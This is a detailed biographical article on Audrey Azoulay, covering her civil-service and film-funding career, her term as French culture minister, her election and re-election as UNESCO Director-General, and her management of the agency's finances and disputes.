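# Audrey Azoulay: from French culture minister to Director-General of UNESCO

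## Training, film administration and the culture ministry, up to 2017

Audrey Azoulay, born in 1972, is a French civil servant who was France's culture minister from February 2016 to May 2017 and Director-General of UNESCO from November 2017 to November 2025. UNESCO, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, is based in Paris. It coordinates international cooperation in education, science, culture and communication, according to the UN News article *France's former Culture Minister appointed new UNESCO chief*. The Director-General serves a four-year term and can be re-elected once. The Executive Board, made up of 58 member states, nominates a candidate, and the General Conference, a meeting of all member states held every two years, appoints the Director-General. Under UNESCO's constitution, the Director-General runs the secretariat, hires its staff and drafts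 the programme and budget. Member states then decide whether to adopt them. The Director-General can propose new international standards but cannot vote on them or make governments fund or follow them.

### A management student at ENA

Azoulay first studied management. According to CCME, Morocco's council for its citizens abroad, she earned a *maîtrise* (then a four-year degree) in the subject from Paris-Dauphine and also studied at Lancaster University in England.

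Biographies differ on Azoulay's qualification from Lancaster. UN News called it a master's degree in business administration. Her official profile at a UN body on internet access, Broadband Commission's *Ms. Audrey Azoulay*, lists a "diploma in Business Administration". The Nobel Prize organisers printed "B.A.", which an English reader takes for a Bachelor of Arts. That version probably comes from wording like "Diploma of BA", used on a conservation congress's speaker page, IUCN's *Mrs Audrey Azoulay*, where BA is apparently short for business administration. The subject is therefore well supported, but the level is uncertain. An MBA is plausible, though "diploma" is the safer description.

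She also graduated from Sciences Po, the Paris institute of political studies, and then from the École nationale d'administration (ENA) in 2000. ENA trained France's senior civil servants until the state replaced it in 2022. Students competed for admission and then for their final ranking, which set the order in which they chose their first posts. Those near the top usually chose the audit court, the highest administrative court or the finance inspectorate. Most of the others became *administrateurs civils*, the career managers of the ministries. Many graduates also went into politics, including François Hollande and Emmanuel Macron. Azoulay became an *administrateur civil*. Her classmate Fleur Pellerin, whom she replaced as minister sixteen years later, joined the audit court, according to the Ministère de la Culture's *Fleur Pellerin 2014-2016*.

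### Broadcasting, audit and the film centre

From 2000 to 2003 Azoulay headed the office for public broadcasting in the state's media directorate. According to the Académie des beaux-arts (2026), the French fine arts academy that elected her a member in June 2026, she worked in the state administration on the regulation and funding of public broadcasters. UN News described this less exactly as holding senior positions in the broadcasting sector, which could suggest that she worked for a channel. She also went on missions for the European Commission as an expert on culture and media law, in countries preparing to join the European Union. Between 2003 and 2006 she did audit work, including a period as a rapporteur for the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court. A rapporteur examines a public body's accounts and drafts the findings.

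In 2006 she joined the Centre national du cinéma et de l'image animée (CNC), the public body that regulates and subsidises French film. She began as deputy director for audiovisual matters, became director of finance and legal affairs in 2007, and was its second-in-command from 2011 to 2014. "It's the film industry that formed me the most professionally," she later said, as quoted in The Local's *Audrey Azoulay, France's 'passionate' arts defender to Unesco chief*.

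The CNC, which dates from 1946, has the unusual arrangement of being funded by taxes that Parliament reserves for it, on the principle that anyone who makes money by showing moving images should help pay for new ones. Azoulay and the CNC's president, Éric Garandeau, explained the system to deputies in May 2011. In the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Le financement des politiques culturelles de l'État par des ressources affectées* (2011), Garandeau mostly makes the case for the policy, while Azoulay supplies most of the detail on what each tax applies to and how much it raises. The taxes raised about €750 million a year in total.

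| Tax | Who pays | Rate | Expected yield, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema tickets (since 1948) | Cinema-goers, through the ticket price | 10.72% of the price | €127 million |
| Television services, channels (since 1984) | Free channels, mainly on advertising and licence-fee income | 5.5% above an €11 million allowance | €316 million |
| Television services, distributors | Cable, satellite and internet companies selling television subscriptions | 0.5% to 4.5% above an €11 million allowance | €267 million |
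| Video (since 1993) and video on demand (since 2004) | The video sector | 2% | About €40 million, by subtraction |

So on a €10 ticket, €1.07 went to the CNC, whether the film was French or American.

The CNC distributes the money in two ways. Automatic aid, which made up 53% of the 2011 budget, lets a producer whose film sells tickets build up a credit to spend on the next one. Selective aid, the other 47%, depends on artistic quality, except for a portion set aside that year for digital conversion. Panels of film professionals advise on each project, and CNC officials decide. The aid covers less of a film's financing than the CNC's reputation suggests. Garandeau put the automatic share at 6% and the selective share at a further 2.7%.

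One form of selective aid is the *avance sur recettes*, an advance against a film's future earnings, which only 5% of applicants obtain. At an earlier hearing, in March 2011, Azoulay explained that successful films repay the advance as their receipts come in, and the money then funds other films. *Des hommes et des dieux* (*Of Gods and Men*) had just made such a repayment. She conceded, in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Éric Garandeau* (2011), that repayments were low against an annual budget of more than €25 million, but defended the scheme as a form of solidarity among film-makers.

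Olivier Carré, the deputy who chaired the May hearing, said that American cinema dominates the world with almost no public aid, while French consumers pay for theirs. He asked whether direct grants would work better than taxing and redistributing. Garandeau replied that cinema visits had reached 206.7 million in 2010, a level last seen in 1967, and that French films had a 35% share at home, compared with 16.5% to 27% for Italian, German and British films in their own markets the year before. But the deputy Marcel Rogemont pointed out that the law also obliges broadcasters such as Canal+ to finance films, for larger sums than the CNC provides. The attendance figures cannot separate the effect of this obligation from that of CNC funding. On costs, Azoulay said overheads were 5.6% of the funds, up 0.6 points because the CNC now collected two of the taxes itself, which saved the state about €10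 million.

### Film law and the move to digital

The Académie des beaux-arts singles out two parts of her work at the CNC: codifying film law and adapting film funding to digital technology.

An ordinance of July 2009 gathered scattered film statutes into a single code and reformed the CNC, according to the centre's *About us*. Azoulay was the CNC's finance and legal director at the time. The code covers relations between cinemas and distributors, taxes and grants, and the penalties for breaking the rules. It also incorporated the "media chronology", which sets how long after its cinema release a film can appear on video or television. The European Audiovisual Observatory judged that the code simplified and updated the law for people in the trade. One article, reproduced by WIPO Lex, places the CNC's president under the direct authority of the culture minister, so Azoulay would oversee her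 former employer when she became minister.

Cinemas had to replace their 35 mm projectors with digital ones, and by March 2011 about 40% of French screens had done so. Under a 2010 law, film distributors contributed to the cost, since digital copies saved them money. The CNC offered grants to roughly a thousand cinemas, none with more than three screens, whose programming or size brought in no such contributions. The first two rounds provided €3.6 million for 77 screens. By May the CNC planned to spend €121 million on equipping cinemas over two years.

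The fiscal problem was more serious. The tax on television services brought in more than three quarters of the CNC's income, and in 2007 Parliament had extended it to internet companies that sold television, telephone and internet access as one package. After a change in VAT, one of these companies, Free, began selling television separately for €1.99 a month, which reduced the taxable amount to almost nothing. Garandeau suggested a low tax on internet services in general, which would end the argument over how much of a subscription counts as television. Azoulay cited precedent, telling the Assemblée nationale that legislators had rewritten the CNC's taxes many times, each time because money had moved to a new medium. She added that the old division of aid between cinema and television was making less sense, since more and more projects served both. Garandeau led this work and Azoulay was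 his deputy, so it is hard to say how much of the policy was her own.

### The Élysée and the ministry

Azoulay joined President Hollande's staff in June 2014 as adviser on culture and communication. He appointed her culture minister on 11 February 2016. She was little known to the public, and CCME introduced her partly as the daughter of André Azoulay, adviser to the king of Morocco. The Bookseller's *Azoulay surprise choice as France's culture minister* cites a report in Libération that she received the offer about an hour before the announcement.

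In a joint statement, unions at the ministry complained of three ministers in four years and of Pellerin's removal while the Senate was still examining her main bill (CGT-Culture, 2016). That bill became the law of 7 July 2016 on freedom of creation, architecture and heritage. Its first article states that artistic creation is free. The law also merged several older kinds of protected historic district into one, the *site patrimonial remarquable*, and created a label for notable recent architecture. The Académie des beaux-arts fairly credits Azoulay with getting the law adopted, but the bill was Pellerin's and was already before the Senate when Azoulay arrived, as Castelain (2016) reported in *Audrey Azoulay replaces Fleur Pellerin as France's culture minister*. Azoulay handled the last five months of the parliamentary work and the follow-up. As part of that follow-up, she returned to the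 film code in 2017 and brought the cabinet an ordinance that simplified the rules for cinema operators, including the guarantees behind "unlimited" cinema passes, and reformed inspections and penalties. She issued it under a power in the 2016 law, as Ministère de la Culture's *Présentation en Conseil des ministres d'une ordonnance modifiant la partie législative* records.

Azoulay played an even smaller part in reforming unemployment insurance for performers and stage technicians. These workers, the *intermittents*, move from one short contract to the next and qualify for benefits after 507 hours of work. In April 2016 employers and unions in the sector agreed to let them accumulate those hours over twelve months instead of ten, with higher employer contributions and a cap on large payouts. A law of August 2015, passed under Pellerin, had already secured the scheme and reformed how the parties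 negotiate it. Guerrin (2016), in *Culture : quand Valls prend le pouvoir*, gave the political credit to Prime Minister Manuel Valls, who had promised in 2014 to preserve the scheme. Guerrin liked Azoulay's start but doubted that she could do much in a year. A fund for lasting jobs in the performing arts, FONPEPS, did begin during her time in office, with €90 million for 2017.

The 2017 budget is her best-known result. The core culture budget rose 6.6%, from €2,739 million to €2,921 million, and more than half of the increase went to one programme, covering arts education and wider access to culture. Broader totals are also cited. The €3.6 billion figure (up 5.5%) includes research and the media, and the €10 billion figure adds public broadcasting and tax breaks. The ministry presented the €3.6 billion as a record, but the tables in its press kit, *Projet de loi de finances 2017*, show that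 the core budget was only 2.8% above its 2012 level, before adjusting for inflation. Much of the rise made up for cuts early in Hollande's term, and the recovery had started in the 2016 budget, before she took office.

Two small programmes recur in her official biographies. Création en cours, which started in late 2016 while she was minister, sent young artists into schools to make a work with the pupils and had €2 million for 2017. Micro-Folies are local digital arts venues that draw on several national cultural institutions. The Broadband Commission profile credits Azoulay with creating them, but her ministry's budget document attributes the initiative to La Villette, a public arts centre in Paris. She supported the idea and funded its expansion.

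### Heritage in war zones

Azoulay's strongest claim to have started something is her work on endangered heritage, which also brought her closest to UNESCO's own field. While she was at the Élysée, the armed group Islamic State was destroying and looting ancient sites in Iraq and Syria. According to the Broadband Commission, she initiated a French plan to protect endangered heritage in 2014 and carried it out as minister. The Académie des beaux-arts writes that she contributed to making the subject a priority of French foreign policy, which fits the facts better, since others had a large part in it. Hollande commissioned proposals from Jean-Luc Martinez, then head of the Louvre, who delivered them in November 2015.

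The plan's most lasting result is ALIPH, the International Alliance for the Protection of Heritage in Conflict Areas. France and the United Arab Emirates announced the fund in Abu Dhabi in December 2016, and it was legally established as a foundation in Geneva in March 2017. It uses money from governments and private donors to fund work such as emergency protection and restoration.

On 24 March 2017 Azoulay presented Resolution 2347, drafted by France and Italy, to the UN Security Council, which adopted it unanimously. It was the Council's first resolution devoted entirely to heritage, though the Council had acted on the subject before, notably in 2015, when it banned trade in antiquities looted from Iraq and Syria. The resolution applies to armed conflicts anywhere. The Council affirmed that unlawful attacks on historic monuments, or on buildings dedicated to religion, education, art or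 science, can amount to war crimes, and it urged states to act against trafficking in cultural property. The resolution gave the Council's political backing to an existing rule on war crimes, under which the International Criminal Court had convicted a man in September 2016 for destroying shrines in Timbuktu.

France had entered Azoulay as its candidate to lead UNESCO before she left the ministry on 10 May 2017, when Hollande's last government resigned.

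## How she was elected, re-elected and succeeded at UNESCO

A Director-General has to win two votes. The first, in the Executive Board, is the more competitive. Each state on the Board casts one secret vote, and the winner needs a simple majority, according to UN News' *Voting for next chief of UNESCO moves into third round* (2009), which means 30 of the 58 votes. If nobody reaches 30, the Board votes again, and candidates with little support tend to withdraw between rounds. After four rounds without a winner, the two leading candidates go into a final ballot. A tie in that ballot is settled by drawing lots, according to DW's *UNESCO vote*, published during the 2009 election.

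The Board then sends a single name to the General Conference, where each member state has one vote and a simple majority of those present and voting decides. Under the *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), a state normally loses its vote if it owes more than two years' dues. The Conference has never rejected the Board's recommendation, according to AFP's *UNESCO board backs Egyptian for chief after US row* (2025), so governments do most of their bargaining before the Board finishes voting.

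### From nine candidates to two in 2017

Governments nominated nine candidates for Director-General in 2017 (UNESCO, 2017). Four came from Arab states: Hamad bin Abdulaziz al-Kawari of Qatar, Moushira Khattab of Egypt, Vera El-Khoury Lacoeuilhe of Lebanon and Saleh Al-Hasnawi of Iraq. Azoulay's other rivals were Qian Tang of China, Pham Sanh Chau of Viet Nam, Polad Bülbüloglu of Azerbaijan and Juan Alfonso Fuentes Soria of Guatemala. Seven candidates were still running at the start of October, according to DW's *Audrey Azoulay selected as next UNESCO head* (2017).

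Voting began on Monday 9 October. Al-Kawari, a former culture minister, led the first round, and Khattab, a career diplomat, came third with 11 votes.

| Ballot | Azoulay | Al-Kawari | Khattab | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second round, 10 October | 13 | 20 | 12 | 13 (by subtraction) |
| Third round, 11 October | 18 | 18 | 13 | 9 |
| Fourth round, 12 October | 18 | 22 | 18 | None left |
| Tie-break, 13 October | 31 | Not on the ballot | 25 | None left |
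| Final, 13 October | 30 | 28 | Eliminated | None left |

The second-round figures come from Pan-African News Wire's *Egypt's Candidate for UNESCO Chief Finishes 3rd in Second Runoff* (2017). Arab News' *France, Qatar neck-and-neck for UNESCO chief* (2017) reported that Azoulay drew level with al-Kawari the next day, at 18 votes each. Tang, who had five votes, and El-Khoury, who had four, then withdrew. French diplomats expected Azoulay to benefit from the withdrawals, but her total stayed at 18, while Khattab gained five votes and al-Kawari four.

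That guaranteed al-Kawari a place in the final and left two candidates tied for second. This had never happened before at the agency, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UNESCO*. The Board held an extra ballot on the Friday to decide who would face him that evening, as The Times of Israel's *Qatari candidate reaches final round in UNESCO chief vote* (2017) reported. This is why some reports count six rounds rather than UNESCO's five.

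The ballots were secret, so individual votes cannot be traced between rounds, but the totals suggest how they moved. In the tie-break, the 22 states that had backed al-Kawari had to choose between his two rivals or abstain. Azoulay's total rose by 13 and Khattab's by seven. In the final, after Khattab's 18 supporters had faced a similar choice, Azoulay's total was 12 higher than in the fourth round and al-Kawari's was six higher. If the other votes held steady, France was the second choice of most of Qatar's supporters and most of Egypt's. Fewer than a third of the Board had made Azoulay their first choice on the Thursday, but she beat both remaining opponents in head-to-head votes.

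Azoulay beat al-Kawari by only 30 votes to 28 in the final. If one state had switched from her to him, the vote would have tied, and under the rule in force in 2009 the Board could have ended up drawing lots.

### Why a late candidate won

Azoulay seemed unlikely to win when she entered the race. She announced her candidacy at the last minute, in March 2017, and could not campaign fully until she left the ministry in May, according to Dawn's *Former French minister elected Unesco chief* (2017). Al-Kawari had been campaigning for two and a half years, and Qatar had raised its contributions to UNESCO. No Arab had led the agency, and Arab governments thought it was their region's turn.

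Her support at home was uneven too. Noce (2017), in *Audrey Azoulay, former French culture minister, to be Unesco's next director-general*, cited diplomatic sources who said President Hollande had backed her against his foreign ministry's advice. Noce also reported a dispute over the part of her record most relevant to the job, the protection of heritage in war zones. Jack Lang, France's special envoy for that effort, had said publicly that she "made things very difficult for the project". His remark is hard to reconcile with the official biographies that credit her with starting the plan.

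A poor first round is no great handicap at UNESCO, however. Irina Bokova of Bulgaria, Azoulay's predecessor, began the 2009 election with only eight votes and still beat the Egyptian candidate. A candidate who starts behind can win only if the front-runner cannot pick up the votes of those who drop out, as happened in 2017 because of the Gulf crisis.

In June of that year Saudi Arabia, Egypt and their allies had cut ties with Qatar, accusing it of supporting hardline Islamists and objecting to its links with Iran. The Arab states could not agree on one of their four candidates. Al-Kawari failed to win over his Gulf neighbours, and *UNESCO Gets First Jewish Director, Day After U.S. Leaves Over 'Anti-Israel' Bias* (2017) treated Azoulay's victory as proof that the split was still deep. Once Khattab was out of the race, Egypt's foreign minister, Sameh Shoukry, "urged all his friends to vote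 for France", a member of her delegation said in Arab News' *Qatar loses UNESCO bid* (2017).

France also campaigned for Azoulay. President Macron, who endorsed her after succeeding Hollande, and his foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, supported her candidacy, and a diplomatic cell followed the election and sought votes. Morocco lobbied for her from the beginning, especially among African countries close to it, according to diplomatic sources cited by Asharq Al-Awsat. France presented her as someone who could calm the agency's quarrels over Israel, an argument that became stronger when the United States announced its withdrawal the day before the final. She won by two votes, so any of these efforts may have decided the result. Egypt's appeal is the most likely to have done so, since it came between the tie-break and the final and was aimed at the states whose candidate had just lost.

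The campaign left some bitterness. French media reported that Qatar had invited Board members on an all-expenses-paid trip to Doha. The Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish rights organisation, accused al-Kawari of keeping silent about antisemitic books at a Doha fair while he was minister. Shoukry complained to Bokova about the integrity of the vote, and DW mentions a request for an official inquiry into alleged vote-buying. El-Khoury said the contest had shown that members "did not give a damn" about the candidates' programmes. She had just lost, but the vote count largely supports her claim, since Azoulay's 30 votes reflected whom governments wanted to stop more than what Azoulay proposed to do.

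### The host-country objection

UNESCO is based in France, and UN custom, as Noce describes it, is that a country hosting an agency does not also run it. A host government already has the agency nearby, and putting one of its former ministers in charge could give it more influence than other members will accept.

Azoulay answered that France was "perfectly legitimate on the subject of culture, education and sciences". This defended France's qualifications, which few people doubted, but left open the question of influence. A better reply is that UNESCO's constitution sets no condition of nationality, forbids the Director-General to seek or receive instructions from any government, and commits member states not to try to influence her. The custom was also weaker than it sounded, since a Frenchman, René Maheu, had led UNESCO from 1962 to 1974.

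Still, the constitutional rule governs how a Director-General behaves in office. Only Azoulay's own conduct could remove the suspicion that arose because the host country's president and foreign minister had campaigned for her. Thirty states on the Board were willing to take that risk, or at least preferred it to the alternative.

### The Conference's vote

The General Conference confirmed Azoulay on 10 November 2017 by 131 votes to 19, or 87% of the votes cast for or against. Not all of the 195 member states could vote, as McKenzie (2017) pointed out in *New UNESCO Director-General Aims to Bridge Divides*. The margin was much wider than in the Board's vote, but delegates had only one candidate to consider, and refusing her would have meant overturning the Board for the first time. The result shows that the losing side mostly accepted the outcome, but not how many states would have chosen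 her from the original nine candidates.

At her investiture on 13 November, Zimbabwe's ambassador, speaking for UNESCO's 48 African members, mentioned Azoulay's African roots and greeted her "as a sister". Azoulay said at the ceremony that she came from both France and Morocco.

She took office on 15 November, the second woman to hold the post. UN News and IISD (2017), a research institute that reports on UN meetings, count her as the eleventh Director-General, which is consistent with her successor being numbered the twelfth. Some reference works list her as the tenth.

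### Re-election without an opponent

She ran unopposed in 2021. The Board recommended her with 55 of 57 votes and two abstentions, according to the Moroccan news agency MAP. On 9 November the Conference gave her 155 of the 169 ballots cast, a figure also reported in UNRIC's *Audrey Azoulay a grande maggioranza rieletta alla guida dell'UNESCO*. Nine states voted against her and one abstained, according to an agency report carried by NDTV. The other four ballots are unexplained and may have been blank or invalid.

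Azoulay called the result "a sign of regained unity", and the vote gives this some support. Votes against her had fallen from 19 to nine, and no government put up a rival, four years after what Reuters' *UNESCO chief re-elected for second-term* (2021) recalled as a "bitter campaign". The departure of the United States and Israel between the two votes does not explain the improvement, because both had stopped paying their dues in 2011 and so probably could not have voted at the 2017 Conference under the arrears rule.

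Republic World's *Azoulay re-elected for second term as UNESCO chief* (2021) called the election "largely symbolic", which is fair. A government that was merely content with her, or that saw no point in annoying a Director-General who was certain to stay, would have voted the same way as an enthusiastic one. The 155 votes are good evidence that she had no organised opposition, but they show little about how strongly members supported her and nothing about how she would have done against a rival candidate.

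### The succession in 2025

Azoulay could not stand again after two terms. Three people applied to succeed her: Khaled El-Enany, an Egyptologist who had been Egypt's minister of antiquities and later also of tourism; Firmin Edouard Matoko of the Republic of Congo; and Gabriela Ramos of Mexico. The UK National Commission for UNESCO's *Candidates for next Director-General of UNESCO announced* linked to recordings of their interviews before the Board. Ramos withdrew abruptly in August, according to TimesLIVE's *Battle for Unesco* (2025).

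On 6 October 2025 the Board chose El-Enany over Matoko by 55 votes to 2. The United States, which had announced a second withdrawal, did not vote. A month later in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, the General Conference gave him 172 of 174 ballots, as Smedley (2025) reported for the UK commission. He took office on 15 November as the first Director-General from an Arab country and the second from Africa, after Amadou Mahtar Mbow of Senegal.

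The race differed sharply from the one in 2017, in large part because there was only one Arab candidate. El-Enany had also started early, in April 2023, and built strong regional backing, according to *UN cultural agency selects Egypt's El-Enany as new chief* (Irish, 2025). By his own account, he visited 65 countries. He won easily even though conservationists in Egypt accused his ministry of failing to protect sensitive sites in Cairo and Sinai. El-Khoury, who had complained bluntly about the 2017 race, now chaired the Board and announced the result.

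El-Enany's margins measure support for him, and there is little evidence that they were also a verdict on Azoulay, even though Matoko, her administration's de facto foreign minister until March, received only two votes. El-Enany had a long head start and did not promise a break with Azoulay's approach. *Egyptian professor and former minister of antiquities tapped to be next Unesco* (Harris, 2025) quotes him offering "depoliticised technical deliberations". Azoulay had promised much the same in 2017, when she told Garrus (2017), in *UNESCO's new head vows to restore 'unity' to troubled agency*, that UNESCO must "nip divisive issues in the bud".

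### Since November 2025

Azoulay now chairs the Fondation La France s'engage, a French foundation that helps social projects grow. In the editorial she signed as the foundation's president in its *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2025), she wrote that thirteen companies had joined the four that founded the organisation.

On 24 June 2026 the Académie des beaux-arts, which advises the French authorities on artistic matters and supports artists through prizes and grants, elected Azoulay to seat IV of its section of free members. The section's nine members are artists whose fields the other sections do not cover, or prominent figures from the art world. The seat became vacant when Muriel Mayette-Holtz moved to the section for directors. On the same day, the academy elected the broadcaster Stéphane Bern to another seat in the section. Its statutes required the President of the Republic to approve both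 elections. The academy says that Azoulay also sits on several other bodies but does not name them.

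## How she ran UNESCO: money, diplomacy and disputed management

When Azoulay took over in November 2017, the United States, UNESCO's largest contributor, had not paid its dues for six years. UNESCO had admitted Palestine as a full member in October 2011, and American laws of 1990 and 1994 bar payments to any UN body that does so. Israel stopped paying too. UNESCO lost about $75 million that year and had to cut some $188 million, or 29%, over 2012–2013, according to Goitsemang (2026), in *Review of management and administration*. Gaeimelwe Goitsemang is an inspector at the Joint Inspection Unit, which reviews the management of UN bodies.

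The United States announced its withdrawal during the 2017 election for Director-General, citing its arrears, the need for reform and bias against Israel. Israel said it would leave too. Under UNESCO's constitution, a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after the notice, so both countries stayed members through Azoulay's first year and left at the end of 2018, and Israel has not returned.

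### Dues and donations

UNESCO's two main sources of money are assessed and voluntary contributions. Each member state's assessed contribution is a fixed percentage of the regular budget, based mostly on the size of its economy. The United States owes 22% when it is a member, and China now owes 19%. Voluntary contributions are additional money that governments, foundations and companies give, usually for projects they choose.

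| Two-year budget | Assessed contributions ($ million) | Voluntary contributions ($ million) | Voluntary share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | 667.0 | 392.0 | 37% |
| 2018–2019 | 595.2 | 600.2 | 50% |
| 2020–2021 | 534.6 | 767.6 | 59% |
| 2022–2023 | 534.6 | 886.0 | 62% |
| 2024–2025 | 685.4 | 1,089.7 | 61% |

Goitsemang took these sums from approved budgets, so they may differ from what UNESCO received. The shares are calculated from his figures and exclude two smaller sources, which totaled $113 million in 2024–2025.

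Despite the swings in the assessed column, the other members' dues stayed roughly flat in cash throughout Azoulay's tenure, and inflation reduced what they could buy. The 2016–2017 budget still included American dues, 22% of the total, that nobody expected to arrive. Without them, it comes to about $520 million, slightly less than the budget for 2020–2021. The increase of $150.8 million in 2024–2025 is 22% of the new total, exactly the share of the returning United States.

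Money from donors nearly tripled. In October 2024, Azoulay told the Executive Board that voluntary contributions had passed $300 million in nine months, almost 20% more than at the same point in the previous two-year budget (UNESCO, 2024). Nearly 40% of this money benefited Africa. Contributions for the full year reached a record $496 million.

About 85% of voluntary money is tightly earmarked, so UNESCO can spend it only on the purpose the donor has named. Goitsemang warned that UNESCO risked becoming a "project factory" in which donors' preferences displace the priorities members have agreed. Managers told him that donor funds were also paying for staff and statutory work that dues ought to cover. UNESCO's management replied that donors and member states impose these restrictions and that the agency has limited means of raising less restricted money. That is a fair defence, since a Director-General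 cannot set the dues.

Project money also changed who works at UNESCO. Between 2018 and 2024, staff numbers rose by 15%, to 2,535, while the number of consultants and others on non-staff contracts rose by 31%, to 2,525. Non-staff workers cost less and are easier to let go when a project ends, but they lack the protections of international civil servants. UNESCO said it could regularise their position only if the budget allowed.

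### The Jerusalem texts

The quarrels over Israel mostly concerned heritage. In October 2016 the Board adopted a text on Jerusalem that used only Muslim names for the hilltop compound sacred to Jews and Muslims, and Israel suspended cooperation with UNESCO. In July 2017 the World Heritage Committee, whose 21 member states decide which sites to protect, listed the old town of Hebron as an endangered Palestinian site.

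Azoulay had no vote on such texts, but she could bring the parties together before members considered them. If the parties agreed on wording, the members adopted it without a vote. If not, she encouraged them to postpone the matter. In June 2018, the World Heritage Committee, meeting in Bahrain, adopted by consensus a text on Jerusalem's Old City that Israeli, Palestinian and Jordanian diplomats had negotiated beforehand. The Board handled its own resolutions similarly that year, keeping the decision short and moving the disputed language to an annex, so that one side could point to the text and the other could say it had not endorsed it.

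Putting off the dispute did not settle it. The contested claims stayed on file in the annexes, the same items returned to the agenda, and no party gave up its position on who has rights over the sites. Israel and the United States left UNESCO on schedule, six months after the agreement in Bahrain. In September 2023 the committee listed ancient Jericho as a site in Palestine, and Israel protested again.

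All this is true, but UNESCO could never have settled the status of Jerusalem. It is more reasonable to judge the method by whether it kept the dispute from stopping the agency's other work, and by that standard it did fairly well. Members spent less time on divisive votes that changed nothing on the ground. But the method depended on goodwill from all three parties, and no rule required them to use it again.

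### Rebuilding Mosul

The reconstruction of Mosul, in northern Iraq, was the largest practical project of Azoulay's tenure and a good example of what earmarked money can do. Islamic State held the city from 2014 to 2017. As Iraqi forces closed in, the group blew up the al-Nouri mosque and its leaning minaret, al-Hadba, which had stood for more than eight centuries. Azoulay launched the "Revive the Spirit of Mosul" programme in February 2018.

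UNESCO raised about $115 million. The United Arab Emirates promised $50.4 million in April 2018 for the mosque and minaret, and later extended its support to two churches, al-Tahira and Our Lady of the Hour. The European Union was the other main donor and paid mostly for houses and for training young people in building trades. Workers restored 124 houses in the Old City and rebuilt the minaret with many of its original bricks. Iraq's prime minister inaugurated the mosque and minaret in September 2025, two months before Azoulay left office.

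Some Iraqi architects objected to the design that won UNESCO's competition for the mosque complex in 2021 because they thought it looked more like the Gulf than Mosul. The 124 houses were also only a small part of the Old City's recovery, since the fighting had damaged thousands of buildings there. Still, UNESCO rebuilt the particular monuments it had promised to. This fits Goitsemang's finding that the agency's programmes with a clear scope, such as World Heritage sites, generally do better at attracting money and delivering results.

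### The United States returns and leaves again

Azoulay lobbied in Washington for the United States to return. The legal obstacle was the ban on funding, which Congress agreed to waive for UNESCO in December 2022. American officials argued that the country's absence was helping China to shape international standards, including those for artificial intelligence and technology education. In June 2023 the member states accepted the American proposal by 132 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions, and the United States rejoined on 10 July. It pledged to repay about $612 million in arrears from 2011 to 2018.

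Azoulay can claim part of the credit for the United States' return to UNESCO, because the truce over Jerusalem and the changes to the agency's management helped supporters argue for it. But Congress and President Biden made the decision, and competition with China probably influenced them more than anything she had done.

On 22 July 2025, two years after the United States rejoined UNESCO, the State Department announced that the country would withdraw again, effective 31 December 2026. It accused UNESCO of promoting divisive social and cultural causes and called the admission of Palestine highly problematic. Azoulay said she regretted the decision but had prepared for it. She argued that the reasons were the same as seven years earlier although the situation had changed, and pointed to UNESCO's work on Holocaust education. She added that the agency was not planning layoffs.

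She based her reassurance on the United States providing 8% of UNESCO's overall funding, a figure Firstpost also gives. This is consistent with the 22% in the inspector's review, since $151 million in dues is 8% of a total budget of almost $1.9 billion, including donations. But the 8% figure makes the loss look easier to absorb than it is, because UNESCO cannot spend money donated for a mosque or a school programme on accountants or Board meetings. The 22% figure is a better measure of the loss to the work that dues pay for.

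Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* (2025) records that member states also shared a sense of urgency about the finances at the Board's session that October. Goitsemang judged that UNESCO's planning for unpaid dues was still reactive, even though the agency had been through the same shock in 2011. Azoulay had made UNESCO less dependent on American money overall, but its regular budget was about as exposed as before.

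### What the inspector found

Goitsemang's team gathered its evidence between April and August 2025, while Azoulay was in office. It surveyed staff and member states and interviewed 149 people in about 120 meetings. UNESCO received the final report in March 2026, after El-Enany had succeeded her. His administration therefore wrote UNESCO's official *Management Response*, in which it notes that the review took place under the previous administration. Azoulay does not appear to have answered the report in public, so the closest thing to a defence from her side is what her managers told the inspectors.

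Alongside his criticisms, Goitsemang credited the "strategic transformation" that Azoulay launched in 2018 with making senior decision-making more structured. He also saw progress in fundraising, public visibility, the ethics office and the recruitment system, and named the ethics of AI, world heritage and the protection of journalists as areas where UNESCO's authority is clear. He considered the reforms of the administration and the field offices steps forward, though incomplete. Seven of his thirteen formal recommendations are addressed to the Board, whose overloaded agendas he also criticised. Some delegations had refused even to use the electronic voting system installed in one of its meeting rooms.

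His sharpest criticism is that Azoulay's relations with that Board were strained and that she took part in its sessions infrequently. Of 28 Board members surveyed, 67% said that information was regularly withheld from member states. Twelve found the division of responsibility between the Director-General and the governing bodies unclear. Others said, and he agreed, that the rules were clear but not always respected.

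However, she did respond to members' statements at the Board's October session. In her 17-page reply, *Discours d'Audrey Azoulay, Directrice générale de l'UNESCO* (Azoulay, 2024), she cited a finding that 78% of member states saw UNESCO's role in global challenges as decisive. That figure shows confidence in the agency but has little bearing on whether she shared enough information with the people overseeing her. Goitsemang noted a complaint from the other side, that the Board meddles in day-to-day management. UNESCO now says that El-Enany's participation in Board sessions "is ensured" and that he holds regular coordination meetings with the heads of the governing bodies.

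The criticism of her private office, known as the Cabinet, is more about structure. Goitsemang found that several advisers had overlapping jobs, which slowed decisions and made it harder to tell who was responsible for them. Their contracts were not tied to the Director-General's term, so a successor could inherit a team chosen by someone else. He says it had long been customary for Cabinet members to stay on, so Azoulay did not create the problem, although she had eight years to fix it. UNESCO accepted the recommendation and will propose by the end of 2027 that outsiders hired for the office leave with the Director-General unless they win a permanent post in open competition.

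UNESCO also had no special rules for employees who run for Director-General. They could stay in their posts while campaigning, did not have to take leave or disclose conflicts of interest, and had no protection from retaliation. This mattered in 2025 because two of the three applicants, Matoko and Ramos, had been assistant directors-general under Azoulay. The review names neither of them and describes no misconduct by a candidate. The Board has as much power as the Director-General to write the missing rules. UNESCO supports adopting such rules, and the Board took up the subject in April 2026.

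### Appointments and staff complaints

UNESCO's recruitment rules gave Azoulay a great deal of discretion. For professional fixed-term posts, a panel proposed at least two qualified candidates, usually three, and the Director-General could choose any of them. Posts for directors and heads of field offices did not go through the Appointment Review Board, the internal body that checks most other fixed-term appointments. Goitsemang accepted that this was within the regulations, but found that it caused delays and that the files did not always explain the choice.

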